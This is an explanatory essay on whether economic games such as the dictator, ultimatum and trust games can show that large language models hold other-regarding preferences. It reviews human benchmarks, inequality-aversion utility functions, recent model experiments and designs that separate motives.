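# Can behavioural tests show that an AI system has other-regarding preferences?

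## What economic games measure and what an other-regarding preference is

Economic games are short experiments in which people divide or exchange money under fixed rules. Economists have used them since the early 1980s to study how much people care about what others get. More recently, researchers have run them on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. The models often split the money evenly, and researchers have described this as fairness, altruism or a prosocial preference. Whether the choices support those descriptions depends on what the games can measure and what we mean by a preference.

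### The three games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about her own money gives nothing. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023), a review of the field, puts average giving at around 20% of the sum. The more common benchmark, about 28%, comes from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-study of 129 experiments. Few participants gave close to that average. *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015), which summarises the same data, reports that 36% gave nothing and the rest gave about 43% on average.

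The benchmark also changes with the options offered. When Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-ran Engel's analysis, most of it held up, but they found that people give less in versions where the dictator may also take money from the other player. This is somewhat hard to explain if people give simply because they value the other person's payoff, since someone who prefers to give $2 out of $10 should still prefer that when they could also take a dollar.

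The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest possible amount. People don't play this way. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) reports a mean offer of 41.5% of the sum across several meta-analyses, with an even split the most common offer. The lowest offer responders will accept averages about 27%, and they reject 16% of offers.

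A purely selfish proposer in the ultimatum game might also offer 41.5%, so an offer of that size is not necessarily generous. Suppose the chance of rejection falls in a straight line from 100% for an offer of nothing to zero for an offer of half, which is the line Schank and Miller plot beside the observed rejection rates. An offer of 30% is then accepted 60% of the time and earns the proposer 42% of the sum on average. An offer of 40% earns 48%, and an offer of half earns 50%, the most any offer can earn, so a selfish proposer facing these responders would split the sum evenly. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, people give less. Financial self-interest does not explain the responder's refusals in the ultimatum game, since she gives up money to reduce the proposer's payoff and gains none in return.

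In the trust game, an investor starts with an amount such as $10 and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, so a self-interested investor who expects this sends nothing. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent half of what they had and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. *The determinants of trust*, a more recent study of representative samples in six countries, reports similar figures, with investors sending 6 of 10 units and trustees returning 34%. At the pooled rates, an investor who sends $5 turns it into $15, gets back $5.55 if the trustee started with nothing, and ends up only 55 cents better off than if she had kept everything. Because the amount she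 sends depends partly on what she expects back, the trustee's choice is the better measure of concern for another person, although it also reflects the wish to return a favour.

Fehr and Charness explain that in each game a player has a simple choice that maximises their money, so systematic departures from it point to something other than self-interest. To rule out ordinary reasons for being nice, experimenters pay real money, keep the players anonymous and let them meet only once. Some departures persist even with stakes of up to $10,000.

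Even so, what we can infer about a preference from a choice depends on the rules of the game. Suppose two responders who would each reject anything below 40% in an ordinary ultimatum game compete for a single offer of 3%. If one accepts and the other refuses, the one who accepts gets the 3% and the proposer keeps 97%. A responder who expects her rival to accept cannot prevent the unfair result by refusing, so she may as well take the money. She then acts like a selfish player, though her preferences have not changed. Conversely, a selfish proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game can act like a fair-minded one by offering half out of caution.

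### Four claims about generous choices

An other-regarding preference is a preference that depends on what happens to someone else, not only on one's own payoff. Fehr and Charness write it as a utility U(own, other), where a self-interested player would have only U(own). The definition covers envy and spite as well as kindness, so a responder who gives up $2 to punish a stingy proposer has an other-regarding preference, as does a dictator who gives half away. Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits someone else, whatever the motive, so prosocial behaviour and other-regarding preferences can each occur without the other.

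The word "preference" does a lot of work here. For many economists a preference is simply the ordering that would explain an agent's choices, inferred from those choices alone, which they call a revealed preference. In everyday speech it is something in the agent that brings the choices about. When someone reports that a language model has prosocial preferences, they could be making any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

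- The choice claim: the model makes prosocial choices.
- The fit claim: its choices fit a stable other-regarding utility function.
- The motive claim: what its choices are ultimately for is a fair outcome or another's benefit.
- The care claim: it cares about another's welfare.

A record of what the model did in a single game is enough to support the choice claim, but the fit claim requires choices from many situations and one function that accounts for all of them.

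### The Fehr-Schmidt function

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known such function in 1999. For two players it is

U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0)

where "own" and "other" are the two money payoffs. At most one of the penalties applies at a time. A player who is behind loses α for every dollar of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β for every dollar of it. If α and β are both zero, she cares only about her own money. If both are positive, she is inequality averse: she dislikes unequal payoffs whichever side of them she is on.

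Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found human averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. Below is the utility a dictator with $10 and those values gets from four possible splits, alongside the utility for a dictator with the same α and a β of 0.6.

| Dictator keeps / gives | Utility, β = 0.331 | Utility, β = 0.6 |
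|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | 6.69 | 4.00 |
| $8 / $2 | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| $5 / $5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| $4 / $6 | 3.07 | 3.07 |

The dictator with the average β keeps everything, and the one with the higher β splits the money evenly. The switch comes at β = 0.5, because each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only when 2β exceeds 1. The average human β therefore predicts no giving, yet people give 28% on average. Differences between people explain part of this mismatch. A population with some members above 0.5 and some below would produce a mixture of zeros and even splits, and much of the human data looks like that. But the function cannot represent someone who prefers giving $2 to both giving nothing and splitting evenly.

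It does better on the ultimatum game. If a responder is offered x dollars out of 10, and x is less than half, her utility is x − 0.467·(10 − 2x) if she accepts and zero if she refuses. She therefore refuses anything under about $2.41, or 24% of the sum, which is close to the average threshold of 27% that Schank and Miller report.

Inequality aversion is one of several other-regarding preferences that economists have proposed. Fehr and Charness rearrange the utility function in a way that makes them easier to compare. When the player is ahead, her utility is (1 − β)·own + β·other. When she is behind, it is (1 + α)·own − α·other. An inequality-averse player thus puts a positive weight on the other person's money when she has more and a negative weight when she has less. An altruist's weight is positive in both cases, and a spiteful player's is negative in both. Someone who cares about the total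 payoff wants the sum of the two to be as large as possible and cares less, or not at all, about who gets it.

These preferences predict different choices when the total payoff is not fixed. Fehr and Charness describe a task in which Charness and Rabin (2002) let people choose between 400 for each player and an allocation of 400 for themselves and 750 for the other. The second option costs the chooser nothing, and 69% took it. An inequality-averse player with the average α would refuse it, since being 350 behind lowers her utility from 400 to about 237. An altruist would accept, and so would someone who wants the largest total. A selfish player would be indifferent, so the 69% could include a fair number of selfish people. In a further task, half of the participants gave up 25 to raise the other's payoff from 400 to 750, which selfishness cannot explain.

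The dominant pattern seems to depend on who is playing. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) asked economics and business students to choose among three-person allocations that all gave the chooser the same payoff. The students' choices depended on the total payoff and the payoff of the worst-off person, but hardly on equality as such. But in Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006), most participants from outside economics, who included students of other subjects and junior bank employees, preferred equality to a larger total.

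The standard dictator game can distinguish few of these motives. The total is $10 however the dictator divides it, so a player who cares only about the total and her own money would keep all of it, as a selfish player would. An even split fits both inequality aversion and a form of altruism in which an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to whoever has less. This matters for language models because the even split is the result researchers report most often, and on its own it does not even identify a utility function. Doing so requires the same player's choices at many prices of giving, both when she has more than the other player and when she has less.

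### Why a good fit leaves the motive open

A function that fits every choice a person makes doesn't describe her reasons for those choices. Two people might divide every sum in the same way, one because she wants the recipient to have the money and the other because she thinks this is how people are supposed to behave.

There is some evidence that the difference is real in humans. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, had 560 people play dictator games and a "generosity game", in which the chooser's own payoff is fixed and she sets only her partner's. They also measured politeness (the tendency to respect others and keep to social norms) and compassion (emotional concern for others), two traits that psychologists usually group together as agreeableness. Politeness went with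 higher giving across all the games, but compassion did not, although the researchers had expected it to matter more where giving was free. These are correlations with questionnaire scores, so they don't prove that nobody gives out of compassion, but they make it risky to assume that generous players are the ones who feel for the recipient.

The motive claim also doesn't establish the care claim. A person can want a fair outcome without any interest in how the recipient's life goes. She might be just as content to have the extra money destroyed, because that would also make the payoffs equal. Caring about someone's welfare means minding whether things go well or badly for them, and money in a game is at best a proxy for how well things go.

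Researchers do not always say whether they are making the fit claim, the motive claim or the care claim. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) are clearer than most in *What Do LLMs Want?*. They make the fit claim, arguing that the dictator-game choices of most of the models they tested are consistent and well described by the Fehr-Schmidt function. They also write that language models are not sentient and do not actually want anything, which rules out the care claim as people ordinarily understand it. Most of the disagreement is about the motive claim, which falls between these two.

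### How researchers get a model to play

A language model cannot sit in a laboratory or hold money, so the experimenter presents the whole game as text. The experimenter usually begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Often this is the single sentence "You are a helpful assistant." Sometimes it also contains a persona, a character for the model to adopt. The experimenter then sends a user message with the rules of the game and a request for a decision.

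One prompt that Cook and colleagues print in full describes a pot of $510 to be divided "between us". The model chooses what proportion to offer the user and replies in a fixed format, with one field for its reasoning and one for the number, so that a program can read the answer. In other versions, Cook and colleagues describe the game from outside and assign the model the part of "Player A", or ask it only to advise Player A.

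Small details in a prompt like this change what the answer could mean. In the $510 version, the recipient is the user, whom the system prompt has just told the model to help, so a large offer might reflect fairness or just helpfulness. The prompt also lets the recipient "reject" the offer, in which case the model keeps the whole pot. In theory, rejection can't hurt a dictator, but the option introduces the language of the ultimatum game. Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, justified an offer of 40% by saying that offers of about that size "are commonly accepted", although it would have lost nothing if the user had refused.

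A model's answer can differ from one run to the next because the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Researchers account for this variation by asking the same question many times. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral wordings of a $10 dictator game and put each one to eight models ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for up to 100 answers per model and condition. Each model answered freely, then reduced its own reply to two numbers, the amount kept and the amount given.

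A researcher who can see the model's output probabilities can measure the whole distribution of offers at once, without sampling noise. Just before the model states its offer, she reads off the probability it assigns to "5", "0" and every other amount. This works less well when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on the particular reasoning it wrote.

In the Einwiller experiments, offers from most of the eight models centred on an even split. When the models did not split evenly, they tended to give away more than half, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that was more often selfish. Cook and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested offered about half, though Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

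Such results differ from the human 28% in two ways. First, the human figure is an average over many people whose choices differ, while a hundred answers from one model are closer to a single person answering a hundred times with her memory wiped in between. A narrow cluster around 50% therefore describes only that one system, not a population. Second, economists pay their participants so that generosity costs them money, whereas the model's $10 exists only in the prompt, and usually so does the recipient. Such details affect people's choices too. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount investors send in the trust game depends on whether the experimenter pays at random and whether the partner is simulated.

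### Evidence from inside the model, and four views

The evidence so far concerns a model's inputs and outputs. Internal evidence concerns the computations between them. A researcher with access to the model can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, and look for a pattern that tracks, for example, the recipient's payoff. She can then add that pattern to the activations or remove it (called steering) and see whether the offer changes.

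Researchers disagree about what it takes to show that a model has an other-regarding preference, and they hold roughly four views. Some think consistent choices are enough, because a preference is just the ordering that explains an agent's choices. On this view, a model whose choices fit an other-regarding utility function has an other-regarding preference. Others think behaviour can settle the matter if the experiments separate motives, using situations in which a player who wants to be fair, one who wants approval and one who follows a norm would each choose differently. A third group thinks evidence from inside the model is needed, because quite different computations can produce the same choices in every test run so far. A fourth group objects to the games themselves, arguing that a language model has nothing of its own to give up, so its "generous" split is not a sacrifice and cannot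 mean the same as a person's.

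## The view that consistent choices are enough

Economists who think consistent choices are enough judge language models by the standard they use for people. An economist infers whether a shopper prefers tea to coffee from what she buys at different prices, without examining her brain. Paul Samuelson developed this revealed-preference approach in the 1930s and 1940s so that economists could study demand without measuring satisfaction. Cook and colleagues apply it to language models. They treat what a model writes in a structured task as a choice and infer its preferences from that.

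One argument for accepting consistent choices as enough evidence of other-regarding preferences is that it holds people and models to the same standard. We call a colleague fair-minded because of how she treats others, without examining her brain. Someone who accepts that standard for people but wants evidence about a model's computations should justify the difference. A system can also fail the standard, because its choices may contradict one another, and then no preference explains them.

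### How choices can contradict each other

Suppose a dictator has ten tokens to divide. In the first round, a token is worth $1 if she keeps it and $2 if she gives it away. She keeps eight, so she gets $8 and the recipient gets $4. In the second round, a token is worth $2 if she keeps it and $1 if she gives it away. She keeps two, so she gets $4 and the recipient gets $8. In each round, she could have produced the other round's outcome with only eight of her tokens. Her first choice therefore implies that she prefers $8 for herself and $4 for the recipient to $4 for herself and $8 for the recipient, and her second choice implies the reverse. No utility function that increases with either player's money fits both choices.

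Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of choices contains no contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a chain of several choices, some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. Economists measure how bad the contradictions are with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means there are none. The dictator in the example scores 0.80, because her choices are consistent only if we suppose that she wasted a fifth of her budget each time.

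James Andreoni and John Miller applied this test to human giving in 2002, using dictator games in which the price of giving varied. They also estimated a utility function,

U = (a·own^ρ + (1 − a)·other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the dictator's own money and ρ governs how readily she trades one player's money for the other's. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of the field, they sorted people into three classes: weakly selfish (a = 0.758, ρ = 0.621), weakly Rawlsian (0.654, −0.350) and weakly utilitarian (0.576, 0.669). A Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, cares most about whoever has least, and a utilitarian cares about the total. The table works out what each class would give from $10 at two prices.

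| Class | Gives if the recipient gets $1 per dollar | Gives if the recipient gets $3 per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly selfish | $0.47 | $2.29 |
| Weakly Rawlsian | $3.84 | $3.19 |
| Weakly utilitarian | $2.84 | $7.85 |

In the ordinary dictator game, the Rawlsian and the utilitarian give amounts only a dollar apart. When giving becomes cheap, the utilitarian gives away most of her money, while the Rawlsian gives slightly less than before because it takes fewer dollars to keep the recipient from falling behind. Varying the price of giving therefore lets a researcher both detect contradictory choices and distinguish preferences that look alike in a single game.

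### Whether there is anything more to a preference

Some philosophers hold a related view called interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, to have a desire is to be a system whose behaviour is best explained by attributing that desire to it. Dennett used the example of a chess computer, whose moves we predict far better by assuming that it wants to win than by following its circuits. He thought it a mistake to look for a further fact about whether it really wants to win. An interpretationist would say that Cook and colleagues concede too much when they write that language models don't actually want anything, because a model values equality if that is the best explanation of its choices.

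This view seems too permissive, since a thermostat behaves as though it wanted the room at 20 degrees. Defenders usually reply that attributing a preference is justified only if it predicts behaviour across many situations better than a simpler description would. For a thermostat, "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts just as well. Similarly, if a language model wrote "50%" in answer to every question about dividing money, "it writes 50%" would predict its answers as well as "it dislikes inequality" does. The two descriptions predict different answers only if the experimenter changes something that would matter to an agent who dislikes inequality, such as the exchange rate.

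### Tests across many budgets

Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) gave GPT models budget tasks of this kind in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. The tasks covered risk, time and consumption as well as sharing. Cook and colleagues summarise the models' choices as highly consistent, sometimes more so than people's.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. In the sharing task, a model divided 100 points between itself and another agent in each of 25 rounds, at exchange rates that changed from round to round. Each model completed the series 100 times. Average scores on Afriat's index were 0.999 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.994 for both GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.968 for Llama 3.1 8B. In comparable human experiments, averages range from 0.860 to 0.967. Simulated players that allocated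 points at random scored significantly lower than all four models, so the task can detect inconsistency.

This is the best evidence for the fit claim in the early literature, though none of these models is current. It has two weaknesses. In the main version, each new round included the earlier rounds and the model's answers, so a model could use them to keep its choices consistent. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 rounds into a single prompt, the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 held up, but those of the two smaller models fell. The smaller models' scores also fell when the prompt offered a list of options instead of asking for an open answer. A stricter test would put every round in a fresh conversation.

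The other weakness is that some very simple rules get a perfect score. A player who gives away half her points in every round, whatever the exchange rate, never contradicts herself. Her choices are exactly those of someone who wants to maximise her own payoff multiplied by the other player's. A player who keeps everything also gets a perfect score. A high score therefore means that some utility function fits the choices, but we need to look at the allocations to know whether the model responded to the exchange rate at all.

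Consistency also doesn't show that a preference belongs to the model in general. Wang and colleagues found that assigning a persona, such as an occupation, changed what the models preferred but not how consistent they were. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) went further and told three models of that year which preference to have. When told to prefer equality or their own interests, the models chose accordingly in every dictator game, but they did poorly with less common preferences such as altruism. The same model can therefore choose consistently as an egalitarian in one conversation and as an egoist in another.

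### Tests across several games

A preference that explains choices in one game should help to explain them in others. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with human players across a set of classic games. In what they called a behavioural Turing test, they drew one choice at random from the model and one from a person, then asked which was more likely to have come from the human population. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, applied the method to five families of chatbots, with 50 answers per game. Llama 3.1 405B performed best, with its choice rated more likely to be human in 46.4% of comparisons. However, the test favours predictable players, because a model that always makes the most common human choice will look more typical than most humans.

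Xie and colleagues' estimates of what the chatbots valued bear more directly on the fit claim. They used a function with a weight b on the player's own payoff and 1 − b on the partner's, and estimated the b at which each player's choices came closest to maximising it. The best value was 0.6 for people and 0.5 for the chatbots, which the researchers describe as an emphasis on fairness. In the simplest form of the function, however, a b of 0.5 gives weight only to the total payoff, not to how it is divided. Every division of $100 in a dictator game then has the same utility, so any choice fits equally well. A second form, which uses the square roots of the payoffs, does favour an even split, and it also gave about 0.5 for the chatbots.

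One function did not fit every game equally well. Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money evenly in the dictator game but offered $90 to $99 out of $100 in the ultimatum game. Fear of rejection could explain a somewhat higher offer, but it is unlikely to explain one that leaves the proposer with $10 or less. With the simpler function, the researchers' measure of inconsistency across games was 0.114 for people, 0.115 for GPT-4o and 0.143 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human figure pools many different people, so we would expect it to be higher than the figure for a single system with one stable preference.

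### The Federal Reserve study

Cook and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to estimate a Fehr-Schmidt function for language models from the dictator game. They chose ten models with downloadable weights so that others could repeat the work. Eight had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and the other two were the larger Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. They varied the size of the pot, whether they asked for a reason, and whether the model divided the money with the user, played Player A or advised Player A. They collected about 120 answers per model.

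As a check, they ran a "pie game", in which Player A divides a pot and Player B chooses which share to take. A selfish Player A should divide the pot evenly, because she will be left with the smaller share. The models' offers clustered around half, but many of the models also offered half in the dictator game, where a selfish player should offer nothing. The pie game results therefore don't show that the models had worked out the incentives.

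Cook and colleagues call the dictator-game preferences consistent because the size of the pot made almost no difference to the share the models offered. This is a much weaker test than Afriat's, because choices can never contradict each other when only the size of the pot changes. Every outcome available with the small pot is also available with the large one, but any split of the large pot adds up to more than the small pot contains.

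### What an even split reveals

In the linear Fehr-Schmidt function, as the previous section showed, a dictator keeps everything if β (her aversion to being ahead) is below 0.5 and gives half if it is above. We can therefore infer from an even split that β is at least 0.5, but we learn almost nothing about α, her aversion to being behind, because a dictator who gives half or less is never behind. Each dollar she gave beyond half would leave her with a dollar less and put her two dollars further behind, lowering her utility by 1 + 2α. She therefore stops at half whether α is 0 or 4, and would give more only if α were below −0.5, meaning that she valued the other player's money more than her own even when she had less.

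The same reasoning applies to selfish-looking choices. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, and Cook and colleagues infer that its inequality aversion is probably quite low. But these offers show only that β is no more than 0.5. The average person's β is also below 0.5 and would produce the same offers.

To estimate the function's parameters, Cook and colleagues added random variation to it. In their random-utility model, the probability of an offer is proportional to exp(v/λ), where v is the offer's Fehr-Schmidt utility as a share of the pot and λ is the amount of noise. When λ is small, a model nearly always makes the offer with the highest utility, and its offers spread out as λ grows. They then looked for the values of α, β and λ that made the observed offers most likely.

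They use α for being ahead and β for being behind, the opposite of Fehr and Schmidt, and report the estimates as logarithms. Converted back and put in Fehr and Schmidt's order, the estimates for Phi 4 are 1.82 for α, 1.48 for β and 0.31 for the noise. β is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model with an estimate except Llama 4 Maverick. These values are strange because someone with a β above 1 would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead over another player. Nunnari and Pozzi found no human estimate that high among 144.

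The method can't actually establish these numbers. Because the pot is fixed, a player who is ahead by a share g of it has (1 + g)/2 for herself, and one who is behind by g has (1 − g)/2. Substituting these into the utility function gives

- when ahead: v = ½ − (β − ½)·g
- when behind: v = ½ − (α + ½)·g

The probabilities depend on only two quantities, (β − ½)/λ and (α + ½)/λ, but there are three unknowns, so many combinations of values fit the data equally well. Phi 4's offers would be exactly as likely with α at 0.21, β at 0.80 and noise λ at 0.095 as with α at zero, β at 0.71 and λ at 0.067. An α of zero would mean that the model doesn't mind being behind at all. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not help distinguish between these combinations.

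### The comparison with people

Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than people are. Their human benchmark comes from Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis cited above. It puts aversion to being behind (α) at 0.425 and aversion to being ahead (β) at 0.291. But Cook and colleagues seem to have matched these values to their own by letter rather than by meaning. They give −0.86 as the human figure for being ahead, which is the logarithm of 0.425, the value for being behind. The correct figure is −1.23, the logarithm of 0.291. For being behind they give −0.71, which corresponds to 0.49 and matches neither average.

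Correcting the mistake widens the gap between models and people, because both corrected human values are lower than the ones Cook and colleagues used. The size of the gap remains unknown, for the reason just given. But a model that mostly offers half still has a β above 0.5, which is above the human average. A β that high isn't unusual for a person. When Fehr and Schmidt first fitted their function to human experiments in 1999, they put 40% of people at a β of 0.6.

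To measure α, an experimenter has to offer the model less than the other player gets and let it respond. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, did this by having language models play both sides of the ultimatum game in 56 settings, with 100 answers for each. A responder who refuses a low offer gives up money to avoid being behind, which is what α measures. They found that the models had a higher β than people but a lower α. Cook and colleagues, using later models, report high values for both, but they estimate α from dictator games alone, so the ultimatum results are better evidence about α.

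Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the Fehr-Schmidt function is flexible enough to "rationalize essentially any observed behavior" in their dictator game. They also tried a task in which some choices could not be rationalized. A jobseeker receives a daily benefit and must accept or refuse a permanent wage, so she should refuse any wage below the benefit. Nearly all the models accepted some of these wages. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost any wage, and no degree of patience could explain its choices. The larger models did better, but for most of them the estimated patience still varied a lot with the details of the task. The task tested patience, not generosity, but the results suggest that the close fit in the dictator game is largely due to how easy that game is to fit.

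### Advising Player A and playing Player A

The same study contains the result that is hardest to reconcile with this view. The table gives approximate offers for seven of the models, calculated from Cook and colleagues' reported regressions.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
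| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral Small 3.2 offered about half the pot when it played Player A, but recommended offering almost nothing when it advised her. The money and the rules were the same in both cases. If the model has a preference about how two players divide a pot, it's hard to see why it would favour an even split in only one of them.

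A defender can reply that preferences depend on roles. A lawyer who splits restaurant bills generously may still seek every dollar for a client without seeming inconsistent. Estimates of α in humans also vary with the situation. Nunnari and Pozzi report a raw average α of 0.63 from games in which the players affect each other's earnings, compared with 0.12 from tasks in which only one person chooses. They suggest that α estimated from the games also reflects a wish to repay good or bad treatment.

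The reply is convincing for the advice prompt, partly because that prompt also differs in ending with a reminder that Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points". A model that recommends an offer of zero may just be following this instruction, which would be little evidence of what it prefers when the choice is its own. On this reading, the behaviour of Phi 4 and OLMo 2 is odder, because they recommended giving away about half even though Player A wanted as many points as possible and could lose nothing by a rejection. Their offers barely changed with the role, but this may only mean that they were ignoring the payoffs.

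The reply is less convincing for the other two prompts. Neither contains the reminder, and in both the model divides the money for itself, yet Mistral Small 3.2 offered 51% to Player B and 29% to the user. Perhaps it has one preference about users and another about strangers, although we would expect an assistant trained to please its users to favour them. Several models' offers also moved towards zero when the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade. A defender could add a condition for each case, but with enough conditions the utility function becomes a list of the answers already collected. To avoid this, she would have to say in advance which features of a role matter and then predict the offers in prompts that nobody has tried.

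Consistent choices can therefore establish the choice claim and, with the right experiments, the fit claim. So far, the fit claim has the strongest support for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on a single kind of budget task. The dictator-game estimates show little more than whether a model's β is above or below 0.5. The motive claim needs further evidence, because the same utility function can fit players with different motives. An interpretationist might accept the motive claim, and perhaps even the care claim, on behavioural evidence alone, but only if the proposed motive predicted the model's behaviour better than rival motives did. Testing that would require situations in which the motives predict different choices.

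## The view that behaviour is enough if experiments separate the motives

Experimental economists and psychologists accept that one game cannot reveal a motive, so they compare two versions of a game that differ only in something that matters to a player with one motive but not to a player with another. Suppose a player in a dictator game gives away $3 of her $10. In a version where nobody can find out what she did, she should still give $3 if she wants the recipient to have the money, but less if she wants approval.

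Researchers who take this approach to language models think behaviour can support the claim that a model has other-regarding preferences, provided the experiments include enough comparisons in which different motives would lead to different choices. Motives matter to us largely because they affect what an agent does when circumstances change, and an experimenter can change the circumstances.

### Controls from experiments on people

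John List tested in 2007 whether dictators give because they want the recipient to have more. He gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to share, and 71% of dictators gave something. Among dictators who could also take up to $1 from the recipient, 35% gave something, and among those who could take up to $5, only 10% did. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar drop in experiments published in 2008. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) collected eight experiments with a taking option, in which average giving was about −17% of the endowment.

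Adding an option to take from the recipient should not change what someone gives if she gives because she prefers the resulting division. One explanation for the drop in giving is that keeping everything is the meanest choice in the ordinary game but a moderate one when taking is possible. If so, many dictators care more about avoiding the meanest option than about the recipient's payoff.

Wording can have a similar effect when the payoffs stay the same. Capraro and colleagues describe a game in which dictators could transfer either everything or nothing, in six versions that differed only in the verb. 5% of dictators were generous when the generous option was to "boost" the recipient, compared with 29% when the selfish option was to "steal". The dictators who responded to the verb were probably following a norm against stealing.

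Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) tested whether dictators want to know how their choices affect the recipient. When dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient and $5 for each, 74% chose the equal split. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs of $6 and $5. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that the dictator's $6 came with $5 for the recipient. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44% did not. Among those whose payoffs matched the original game, only 38% chose the equal split. Someone who wants the recipient to do well has a reason to click, so at least some of the generosity in the original game came from people who would rather not know.

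People can also give simply because they want to follow a norm. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains giving in the dictator game as a way to avoid the discomfort of breaking an equal-split norm, which grows with the size of the deviation and with how much the dictator cares about following rules. The explanation comes from Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, who measured rule-following separately in 2016. They asked people to walk a figure across a screen and stop at red traffic lights, although stopping cost them money and helped nobody. People who waited longer at the lights also tended to give more as dictators.

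Another way to detect norm-following is to vary what other people do. In *The Effect of Social Information in the Dictator Game* (2019), players said whether they would give 50 cents, take 50 cents or do neither, depending on what a dictator in another group had chosen. That dictator's choice did not affect payoffs in the player's own group, so only a player who cared about something other than those payoffs, such as doing what is normal, had a reason to respond to it.

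Some apparent generosity may just be confusion. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013) studied this with a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally, so a contribution benefits the group but costs the contributor more than she gets back. In one version, players didn't know anyone else was involved. They thought they were putting money into a "black box" that returned some amount according to a formula, and they contributed about as much as players who knew about the group. In a later study with Claire El Mouden (2016), people knew they were playing with computers, and many still contributed more when the computers did, which concern for others can't explain because nobody else benefited.

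The best-known attempt to isolate concern for another person is a 1981 psychology experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Students watched a woman called Elaine, an actress, appear to receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others would have to watch them all. A student who only wants to stop feeling upset should leave if she can, but one who is concerned about Elaine should help either way.

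| Students' belief about Elaine | Helped when they had to keep watching | Helped when they could leave |
|---|---|---|
| She is unlike me | 64% | 18% |
| She is like me | 82% | 91% |

The experimenters expected students who thought Elaine was like them to feel more empathy. Those students helped at a high rate whether or not they could leave (82% in one group and 91% in the other), which Batson took as evidence of altruism. Each group contained only 11 students, so the difference between the two rates is one person. Robert Cialdini and others replied that empathic students might have helped to relieve their own sadness, which leaving would not do, or because they saw something of themselves in Elaine. Batson spent much of his career testing such rival explanations one at a time.

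### What sending money in a trust game measures

The trust game is harder to interpret than the dictator game because an investor may send money for several reasons at once. Suppose she expects the trustee to return a share r of the tripled amount, and each dollar the trustee ends up with is worth w to her. Sending $1 then costs her 1 − 3r and leaves the trustee with 3(1 − r), so it is worthwhile if

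3(1 − r)·w > 1 − 3r

A selfish investor, with w at zero, sends money if she expects to get back more than a third. An investor who expects nothing back sends money if w is more than a third. An investor with w at 0.2 who expects a fifth back also sends money, although neither her concern for the trustee nor the expected return would be enough alone. The formula leaves out the investor's attitude to risk. If she dislikes uncertainty, she needs a higher expected return or more concern for the trustee before she sends anything.

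James Cox separated some of these reasons in 2004 with three games. The first was an ordinary trust game. The second was identical except that the trustee could not return anything, which made it a dictator game with tripled gifts. With r fixed at zero, only concern for the trustee's payoff gave the investor a reason to send money. In the third game, players received the same sums that investors and trustees had held after money was sent in the trust game, but no investor had chosen to send anything. The player in the trustee's position then decided how much to hand over. If trustees returned more in the trust game than in this one, the difference was a response to the investor's decision.

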